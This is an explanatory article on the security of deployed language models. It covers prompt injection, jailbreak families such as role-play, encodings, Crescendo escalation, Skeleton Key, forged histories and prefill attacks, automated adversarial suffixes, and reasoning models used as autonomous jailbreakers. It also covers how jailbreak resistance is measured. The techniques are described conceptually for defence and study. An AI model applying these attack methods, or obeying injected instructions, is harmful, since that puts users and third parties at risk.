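# Security Vulnerabilities of Deployed Large Language Models: Jailbreaks, Prompt Injection and Exposure to Cyberattack

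## How a deployed chatbot is built and where it can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it will continue. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing, then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot each combine an LLM with a good deal of ordinary software. Many of these products also search the web, read a user's email or run programs. A model that can act through tools like these is called an agent.

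People attack deployed chatbots in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user persuades the chatbot to break its safety rules. In one form of prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in an email or web page that the chatbot will read, to make it act against its own user. Both attacks work through ordinary language and need no programming error, so the software industry's methods for numbering and patching bugs only partly fit them.

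### The path of one request

When a tenant asks an assistant connected to their mailbox for the deadline to answer their landlord's letter, the assistant's software first puts together a longer text for the model. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on what the assistant is for, which subjects it should avoid, and which tools it has. The earlier turns of the conversation come next, followed by the new question. In many products, a classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs, checks the question around this point and blocks it if it seems forbidden.

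The model has no record of the letter, so the software searches the mailbox and copies the messages that seem to match into the text. Some products always run this search first. In others, the model writes a short request in an agreed format, and the software runs the search and adds the result to the text. Other tools work the same way. The model only produces output, and the program around it acts on some of that output, for example by sending an email or searching the web. A developer can therefore use that program, which is separate from the model, to limit what the assistant does.

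Then the model writes its answer. A second classifier may check the answer and cut it off. The application displays whatever passes on the tenant's screen as formatted text, with links and sometimes images. A chat window that loads an image from the web sends a request to whoever runs the server, so this step also matters for security. Products differ in which of these parts they have. In *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, a talk at the 2024 Black Hat conference, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity described Microsoft's office assistant, which then drew on mail, calendars, Teams chats, stored files and Bing. The results of its searches were, for the model, "just another part of the prompt".

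Before the model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The tokens available to the model when it produces its next output make up its context window. The model uses all of them to calculate how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The system prompt, the tenant's question and the landlord's letter therefore all arrive as one sequence. Developers label the parts and train models to put the developer's instructions first, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and the training only makes the right behaviour more likely. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs with an initial, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that inside an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'".

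The sequence has several authors, though. The developer wrote the system prompt and the tenant wrote the question, but the landlord wrote the letter, and anyone may have written a web page that a search brings in.

### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety rules forbid. The attacker is the user, who controls only their own side of the conversation. The user attacks the provider's rules, but any harm mostly falls on other people, such as the target of a fraud that the chatbot helped to write. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A summary by the network company Cisco lists misuse, meaning output that could harm others, as one of these goals, and most jailbreaks belong in that category.

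Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the input in. For example, a company might sell a translation service that places "translate this" in front of whatever its customers enter. A customer who enters new instructions may get the model to do something other than translate, at the company's expense.

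In indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection (XPIA), an attacker without access to the conversation puts instructions in content that the model will read. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score job applications, and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter has done nothing unusual and may not notice the attack. Anyone who can email the tenant with the connected mailbox is a possible attacker.

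| Attack | Who attacks | What the attacker controls | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Their own messages | The provider, and people whom the forbidden output helps to hurt |
| Direct prompt injection | A user of somebody's application | The text that the application adds to its own instructions | Mainly the developer or business behind the application |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | An email, file or web page that the assistant reads | The user, and often their employer or contacts |

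Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* explains that the NIST taxonomy ranges from "white-box" attackers, who have full knowledge of a system, to "black-box" attackers, who have only limited access. Anyone who downloads an open model can study its inner workings. A commercial chatbot's user sees only its inputs and outputs, and an outsider who plants text in an email often does not see even those.

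On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed publicly that text inside a translation task could make GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, drop the task. The next day the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May, and Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits the report to Jon Cefalu. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and, as Willison recorded, users were soon making it post absurd threats. OpenAI released ChatGPT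 on 30 November, and by the end of the day users had found several jailbreaks, or ways past its refusals.

People have mixed up the two terms ever since, as Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Under Willison's test, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, uses a broader definition. It counts any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even input from a legitimate user, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). On that definition, nearly every jailbreak is also a prompt injection. This obscures a practical difference,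 because someone who jailbreaks their own chatbot gets what they asked for, while an indirect injection makes the chatbot do something its user did not ask for.

### What each new ability adds

If the tenant's assistant has only a chat window, an outsider can barely reach it, because the outsider's text gets in only if the tenant pastes it. An injection usually results in a bad answer.

If a chatbot has web access, anyone who publishes a page may get text in front of the model. A removal firm could hide praise of itself on its own site, much as the candidate did in the CV, and the model might read it when the tenant asks for a good firm. Web access also creates a way for data to leave, since a request to a server carries information to the server's owner. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, Willison's biggest complaint was the lack of detail about prompt injection.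 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, then discussed the risk by name in a long public post, as Willison reported in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*.

Access to email increases the risk much further. An attacker can write to the tenant directly instead of hoping that a search turns up their page, and the mailbox contains things worth stealing. If the assistant can send mail as well as read it, one hostile message might lead it to forward private emails to a stranger, which security researchers call exfiltration, or to write to the landlord in the tenant's name.

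Many assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next, so an attack can have lasting effects. For example, a false note about where to pay the rent could affect an answer months after the tenant deleted the email that planted it. If the assistant can run code, the attack can also reach the files on the machine and any account the assistant can access from it, unless the developer has confined the code to an isolated environment.

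David C's rule of thumb for all of these cases is to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Developers seem to be starting to agree. In the list of LLM risks that OWASP (2026) published in August, "excessive agency", meaning too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, rose from sixth place to third, while prompt injection stayed first. But the ranking rests largely on practitioners' judgement, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that prompt injection would not make the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against it, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare.

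### CVE and CVSS

A flaw found in ordinary software usually gets a CVE, an identifier in the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that a vendor and its customers know they are discussing the same flaw. The US non-profit MITRE maintains the list with support from the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The list held about 327,000 records in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Speakers at a forum of the CVE Program (2026) stressed that a record establishes that a flaw exists, but not whether an organisation should fix it first.

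A separate scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. According to *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), the score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a victim has to do something. It also depends on the damage to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps running).

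Some AI vulnerabilities can be listed and patched like ordinary software flaws. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a database listing, includes a flaw in GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion thread with restricted access. The flaw affected versions from 16.0 onwards, and GitLab fixed it in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. Administrators can check their version number to see whether they are affected.

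Flaws in the model itself are less definite. Chatbots commonly pick each token partly at random, so an attack that works once may fail the next time with the same wording. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targets, for which an attack works. If further training lowers that rate from, say, 40% to 2%, it is not clear that the flaw should be marked as fixed. The same attack may also work on models from several companies.

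NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also publishes models, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that models should rarely get CVEs. A CVE requires a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is still computing its output as designed. In its view, a CVE for the model would only repeat that models of this type are open to this type of attack, and the flaw belongs to the application that failed to control the input or limit the result. NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that somebody has deliberately sabotaged through its training data, because the sabotage is in a particular file that people can track.

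This is a sensible rule for assigning numbers, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the source of the problem. If David C is right that LLMs enforce no boundary between instructions and data, an application's developer can reduce the harm but cannot remove the cause.

The people who run the list have slowly been moving towards a similar position. In January 2025 the CVE Board heard that a working group was still clarifying when AI flaws should get identifiers. By October the group had a draft playbook, and the board's minutes record its view that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. Meanwhile, companies set their own rules. The policy that OpenAI (2025) published in November excludes jailbreaks and generally reserves CVEs for software that OpenAI distributes, so a serious flaw in ChatGPT's servers might never appear on the list. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent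 to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found seven that exclude some reports because the "attack" results from expected model behaviour.

Severity scores also have problems. If an assistant leaks a file after its user asks an ordinary question, the scorer has to decide whether the question counts as an action by the victim. (Researchers call an attack zero-click when it needs nothing beyond normal use of the product.) *SkillVetBench* (2026) scored flaws in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, and found a mean CVSS of 4.16 for command injection but only 1.84 for data exposure. The paper explains that a static score cannot capture the full danger of a data leak, which lies partly in instructions that the agent will follow later. The paper also promotes a rival method, in which an LLM does the judging, so its criticism of CVSS is not neutral. OWASP's scoring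 system for agents, AIVSS, is more conservative. As Lakera's *Why we need OWASP's AIVSS* describes, it keeps the CVSS score as a baseline and adjusts it for features such as autonomy, memory and unpredictable behaviour.

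## Why jailbreaks work

NVIDIA points out that a jailbroken model is still computing its output as designed, and that design explains much of the problem. Safety training, the part of a model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, works by making refusal the most likely continuation of those requests. It does not give the model a list of forbidden subjects to check before answering. A jailbreak is an input that makes some other continuation more likely than refusal.

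### Two gaps in safety training

The best-known explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two causes.

Wei and colleagues call one reason jailbreaks work competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe. These goals are usually compatible, but a user can make them conflict, for example by adding a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer that leaves little room for a refusal. Developers have penalised the model for ignoring harmless instructions, so it tends to comply. Once the answer has begun in a cooperative tone, a refusal would be unlike almost anything in the text the model learned from. An instruction about how to open the answer led GPT-4 to comply with 22% of harmful requests. When Wei and colleagues changed the prescribed opening to a neutral greeting,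 the figure dropped to 6%, which suggests that the original opening accounted for much of the effect.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. The text a model learns to predict covers far more than its safety training does, so the model may understand a request in a form that no safety example took. Wei and colleagues put requests into a standard encoding for sending files as text, and asked for encoded answers. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 38%. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer here only because it mostly failed to understand the encoding, and 91% of its responses were too muddled to classify.

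The researchers tried 30 methods on 32 requests based on the two companies' own red-team tests, which are authorized attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses. When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none, but for every request at least one attack worked on each model. On a further 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the three best methods worked for 96% on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. These rates are from spring 2023 and are now out of date.

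Wei and colleagues' argument that larger models would not solve either problem has held up better. Competing objectives come from what developers reward, and OpenAI's published training method explicitly rewarded a model for staying close to its original predictions even during safety training. Mismatched generalisation remains a problem because safety training has to cover every new ability. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter cannot recognise a harmful message that it cannot decode.

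The evidence for the two causes proposed in *Jailbroken* is indirect. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so their main evidence is that attacks designed from the theory worked. The theory is also better for classifying attacks than for predicting them, because almost any successful jailbreak can be attributed to one of the two causes afterwards. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and described the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

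### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave a more precise account in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by studying what safety training changes within a model's answers. For two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, they compared the base version, which had learned only to predict text, with a version that had been through safety training. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

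The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When researchers wrote the first few words of a refusal for it and let it continue, the most effective opening reduced that rate to 2.1%. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither base model had learned to refuse, but both could finish a refusal that someone else had started, since that is ordinary text prediction. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to start a refusal.

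To find out whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to both versions and compared their predictions at each token. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. The gap was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The arithmetic of prediction allows this shortcut:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

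Safety training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. If something then gets the model past the opening, the second factor is still nearly what it was before training.

The usual training methods do little to prevent this. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to commit a crime and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuation that would earn it a bad score.

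Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which each attack worked.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker supplies the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| The attacker supplies the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
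| The attacker adds an automatically found string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The attacker varies how randomly the model picks tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The extra training made the model only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the model's answers 51.8% of the time before the extra training and 49.5% after. But the automated attack still worked on almost a fifth of requests, so shallow training cannot fully explain why the attack works.

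The shallow layer is also easy to remove by retraining. Six training steps on harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed its predictions most for the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues limited how much those early predictions could change, a full run of the same retraining produced harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% without the limit.

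In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offered a reason why safety training mainly affects the opening of a response. Training changes a model least where its predictions are already good, and even a base model predicts the later part of a refusal fairly well. They proved that if the base model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its predictions, which governs how much training can change them, is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). This bound approaches zero as the model becomes more certain. The proof describes an idealised case, since on two Llama models the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but stayed well short of 1.

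Lyu and colleagues also corrected the earlier account by finding that failure can start in the middle of an answer. A short harmful passage inserted into a refusal could lead the model to continue with harmful content, even when the refusal was already long. Longer refusals are therefore not enough, and the model has to be able to return to refusing at any point.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in newer models by supplying the beginnings of harmful answers and counting how often the models went on to refuse. After 25 tokens, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% on several models, including OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. The deeper training that Qi and colleagues proposed mostly moved the point of failure further into the answer.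 A version of Gemma 2 trained this way refused in 47% to 61% of cases after 500 tokens, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version almost never refused.

Surprisingly, a simple classifier that read the models' internal states at suitable points could separate harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy on the validation data. At least for this attack, the main problem seems to be that training does not connect the model's ability to recognise a harmful answer to its choice of the next token.

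*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that the weakness was still present across a wide range of recent open models. Researchers are making some progress against it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which nearly tripled the suppression of harmful tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) has the model assess a request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of safety training over the whole assessment.

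Someone using an ordinary chat window cannot write the start of the chatbot's answer. Anyone running an open model can, and some companies have offered developers the same option. Anthropic once did, but Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to Agno's software changelog *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). The changelog gives no reason, so safety may not have been the motive. Users without this option have to get the model to begin its answer cooperatively by indirect means, as many jailbreaks do.

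### Families of jailbreak and what each reveals

Surveys tend to group jailbreaks by technique. For instance, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has categories for templates, attacks written by other models and attacks that retrain the model. Grouping jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit is more useful for deciding what to fix.

**Role-play and fiction.** The user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules, or places the forbidden material inside a story. This exploits competing objectives, because users normally want the model to stay in character. In the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, the most successful role-play prompt worked for 97% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4, but for none on Claude v1.3, which was still vulnerable to other methods. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and the training went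 slightly too far, because Claude also refused a harmless question asked in the same way.

Those famous prompts are obsolete, but attacks still use their framing. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) found hypothetical scenarios in about 66% of the attacking messages they analysed, and claims of an educational or research purpose in about 69%. They did not measure how much the framing contributed to the attacks' success.

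**Disguised and translated requests.** Encodings, ciphers, misspellings, synonyms and translation exploit mismatched generalisation. The encoding described earlier got about a third of requests past GPT-4. GPT-4's responses to a simple letter-substitution cipher were unclear 62% of the time. Wei and colleagues guessed that a successor might read such ciphers reliably. They shared their preliminary results with OpenAI and Anthropic before publication, and both companies acknowledged them.

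A developer can add any known disguise to the safety training, but this does not eliminate this family of attacks, because a more capable model understands more disguises. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new experimental evidence for the same cause.

**Gradual escalation.** *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack developed at Microsoft. The user starts with an innocent question on a related subject and moves towards the forbidden one over several turns, building on the model's own replies. No single message looks very alarming. The researchers carried out the attack by hand and succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task, with up to four attempts at each. In two of those cases, both on Google's Gemini, a separate filter reacted to the output.

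They also automated the method and ran it ten times on each of 50 tasks. On GPT-4, it worked in 56.2% of attempts and succeeded at least once on 98% of tasks. On Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so the per-task figures are closer to the practical risk.

A small experiment on getting Llama 2 to swear helps explain the effect. The model's probability of agreeing to the last request was 99.9% after the full lead-up and 17.3% without the first turn. That request referred to the swear word only as "it". When a euphemism replaced "it", the probability was below 1% even after the full lead-up. The earlier conversation, much of which the model had written, made the last request a natural continuation, but a request that stated its subject could still trigger a refusal.

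Defences built for single messages may miss attacks that escalate over a conversation. One such defence, circuit breakers, cut the average success rate of various single-message attacks to 3.8%. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attempts against it were scored as successes. A language model did the scoring and sometimes disagreed with the researchers, so that figure is approximate, but scoring errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Microsoft added the automated attack to PyRIT, its free toolkit for red teams, so that developers can test and train their own models against it. Escalating conversations still worked on most of the 2025 models that Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested, though hardly ever on Claude 4 Sonnet.

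**Claimed changes to the rules.** In June 2024, Russinovich described another method in Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*. The user asks the model to add to its rules rather than abandon them, so that it answers every request and attaches a warning where it would have refused. If the model accepts the change, the user can ask for forbidden material directly. This is again a conflict between following instructions and being safe, but it is also a problem of authority, because the model treats the user as entitled to change its rules.

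Microsoft found that Skeleton Key worked on seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. All seven complied fully across the risk categories tested. GPT-4 resisted unless the request came in the system prompt, which most users cannot edit. Microsoft took this as a sign that separating the developer's instructions from the user's had helped. It informed the other companies before publishing, updated the models behind its Copilot assistants and added detection to the filter it sells to customers. Microsoft ran the tests in April and May 2024, and its post gives no success rates, so the results don't show whether the method works on any current model.

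**Trust in a supplied history.** This family of jailbreaks depends partly on how the service is designed. Many AI services do not store the conversation between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole history each time. The model cannot verify whether it wrote the replies attributed to it. A user can therefore invent an earlier exchange in which the model had already offered to help. In March 2025, Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* reported that this worked on most leading systems. Microsoft allowed up to five attempts per task and counted the task as a success if any attempt worked. ChatGPT and Copilot were immune because they keep the history on their own servers.

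Microsoft suggested two conventional fixes for this flaw. Providers can store the conversation history themselves, or sign it cryptographically so that any change can be detected. Neither fully protects an open model, because its user controls all of its input. Anthropic has since introduced a similar check, with the stated aim of stopping rivals from copying its models by training on their output. When a developer sends back a block of Claude's earlier reasoning, Anthropic checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before it are the ones that produced it. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and new accounts on several slightly older models. It should make some invented histories harder to use, but it is narrower than Microsoft's proposal because it works only when a reasoning block is present.

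### Automated search

A person looking for a jailbreak tries an idea, reads the refusal and tries another. Jailbreaks found this way usually make sense to a reader, and each one takes some ingenuity. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) describes a program that searches numerically instead. The program added a string of tokens to a harmful request and calculated how likely the model was to begin its answer by agreeing. It then tested many small changes to the string, kept the one that made agreement most likely, and repeated.

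A person who gets a refusal learns only that the attempt failed, while the program can measure whether one failed attempt came slightly closer to succeeding than another. If the model is open, the program can also use the model's internal calculations to predict which changes are promising. The finished strings often look like nonsense. They depend on the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues described, because the program searches only for a string that makes the model begin its answer cooperatively, and ordinary prediction produces the rest.

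Zou and colleagues tried to build universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests. They used 25 harmful requests to build one string for each of two open models, then tested each string on 100 other harmful requests. The string for Vicuna worked on 98% of them, and the string for Llama 2 worked on 84%.

Zou and colleagues then tried strings developed on open models against commercial chatbots whose internals they could not access. The attacks succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 66.0% to Google's PaLM 2, counting a request as a success if any of several strings worked. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT models than its table does.) Without the strings, the rates were 1.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.0% for GPT-4. The attacks succeeded on only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2, so even in 2023, success on one model did not guarantee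 success on another. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

A string found on one model can also work on a model trained separately. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why the GPT models did so badly against such strings. A more general reason is that separately trained models can resemble each other internally. Earlier research on image recognition, reviewed in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), had found that different models tend to learn similar fragile features. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) looked for a similar effect in 20 open language models, tested in 380 pairings. Jailbreaks transferred better between models that represented the same prompts in similar ways internally, and no highly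 similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks, however, so similarity is only part of the explanation.

Transfer matters because it lets attackers target commercial models whose internals are secret. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025) stated that nobody had a method for building universal jailbreaks for large frontier models using only their inputs and outputs. An attacker could instead develop a jailbreak on an open model and then use it on a commercial one. The specific strings from 2023 are obsolete, and filters that look for improbable text can catch nonsense strings like these quite easily.

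Other AI models can now conduct the search in ordinary language. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver told four reasoning models, which work through problems before answering, to jailbreak nine target models in ten-turn conversations without further human help. For 97.14% of the 70 harmful requests, at least one pairing of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. When the researchers made the same requests directly, no target reached that score on more than about 4% of them.

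The headline figure counts the best result from 36 pairings of attacker and target, so it is a poor guide to any single chatbot. DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximally harmful answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61.43% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%. The attackers differed just as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with 90% of the requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 succeeded with 12.86%, partly because it kept revealing its plans to the target and sometimes acted to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. Three language models, two of which were also targets, judged the answers. Their agreement ranged from moderate to excellent, depending on the measure, so disagreement between them could hardly explain differences this large.

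Jailbreaking a well-defended chatbot used to take persistence and skill, which limited how many people could do it. If a model can supply both, blocking a particular wording helps less, because the attacker's model can write another. Developers can use the same kind of automated attack to test their own products before release, and Hagendorff and colleagues argue that developers should also train their models to refuse to act as attackers. That training would not stop someone who retrains an open model, so much still depends on how well the target resists. In this study, the weakest and strongest targets were more than 87 percentage points apart.

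## How well leading chatbots resist jailbreaks

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver measured resistance by the share of harmful requests that each chatbot eventually answered in full. Other testers use different measures, and their results can look contradictory. The UK government's testers have jailbroken every system they have tried, while a research non-profit found no reliable jailbreak for the two strongest models it tested in July 2026. Both results are probably right, because the two groups looked for different things and put in different amounts of effort.

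### What testers count

The simplest measure is the attack success rate per attempt. It is a fair way to compare two models, but it understates what an attacker who keeps trying can get. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is then 0.98^50, or about 36%, so

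P(at least one success in 50 attempts) = 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a more than 98% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer cuts the chance per attempt to 0.2%, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is less than 10% after 50 attempts but about 63% after 500.

Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse some requests every time and answer others every time. If a jailbreak always works on 2% of requests and never on the rest, its success rate per attempt is 2%, but trying one request 50 times achieves no more than trying it once. The automated Crescendo attack on GPT-4 showed a milder version of this pattern. It worked in more than half of all attempts but failed all ten attempts on one task, which would be very unlikely if the attempts were independent. Conversely,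 an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The provider may also close an account that sends a run of suspicious requests. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate per target after many attempts directly, rather than calculate it from the rate per attempt.

Other measures estimate how hard a jailbreak is to find. Reusing a universal jailbreak takes almost no effort or money until the provider blocks it, so most of an attacker's effort and money goes into finding one. Testers can report how many hours an expert needed or how much an automated search would cost. But a novice might need a month to find what an expert finds in seven hours, and a cost estimate holds only for a particular set of tools.

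Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a critical survey), argue that the field relies too heavily on attack success rates. They evaluated 13 attacks, five defences and four automated judges on a wider set of measures, including whether an attack gives the same result when repeated and whether it transfers to other models. The results often contradicted the conclusions that success rates alone would support. An attack can score well once but not when repeated. Two attacks with the same score can exploit different weaknesses, so a defence against one may not stop the other.

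All these measures also depend on how a test decides whether an attempt worked. Xu and colleagues count an attempt as successful if a judge, given the original harmful request and the model's answer, finds that the answer fulfils the request's purpose. They don't show the judge the jailbreak, since its wording may hide what the attacker wanted. In large tests the judge is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. It may count an answer as a success when it begins cooperatively but offers nothing specific, or it may miss a harmful answer.

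In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how often jailbreaks succeed. Their judge, a small OpenAI model, scored each answer on how fully it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how many items it contained from a checklist of harmful content. An answer had to pass all three tests to count as a jailbreak. The team then labelled 600 answers by hand. Compared with those labels, the judge wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

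Taken at face value, those error rates distort low and high scores in opposite directions. If a jailbreak really worked on 2% of requests, this judge would report about 3.8%, and more than half of the successes in that figure would be mistakes. If it really worked on 60%, the judge would report about 47%. (For two of the four models in the check, the team chose roughly equal numbers of answers that the judge had passed and failed, so the error rates in an ordinary run would be somewhat different.)

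An answer can also satisfy a judge and still be wrong. The people who labelled the 600 answers were experienced in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology. They assessed whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to check, not whether it was correct. The checklist has a similar limit because the researchers compiled it from the answers of an open model they had jailbroken. A high score is therefore good evidence that the safeguards failed, but weaker evidence that the answer would help anyone cause harm.

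### Expert time in the UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. To test a system's safeguards, AISI experts pose as attackers and develop jailbreaks for that system. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

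AISI also found that the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models without safeguards. This suggests that any loss of accuracy caused by the best jailbreaks gives very little protection once a model stops refusing.

Leading chatbots have become harder to jailbreak, at least in some cases. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system. Jailbreaking the second required a new universal jailbreak and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort, though the attacks performed about equally well once found. AISI attributes this kind of progress to extra layers of protection, including new forms of safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and faster repair of reported jailbreaks.

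Seven hours is still only a working day, although AISI expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack. The added time therefore probably stops more casual misusers than well-funded ones, and it stops nobody once a working jailbreak is public. The comparison also covers only two systems, in the area that developers defend most heavily. AISI notes that it measured compliance, which does not show that a novice could understand the answers or carry them out.

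AISI found much less improvement outside biology. On the same model, its experts found jailbreaks far more quickly for other kinds of requests, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. One reason is that a company may build a monitoring model for a single category of harm and rely on safety training for the others. Another is that some categories have few legitimate uses, so a developer can block them strictly without annoying many customers. Some companies' recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours to break. Open models were among the quickest to break, because an attacker who has a copy can easily remove its refusals and switch off any monitor around it, and the developer cannot repair that copy afterwards.

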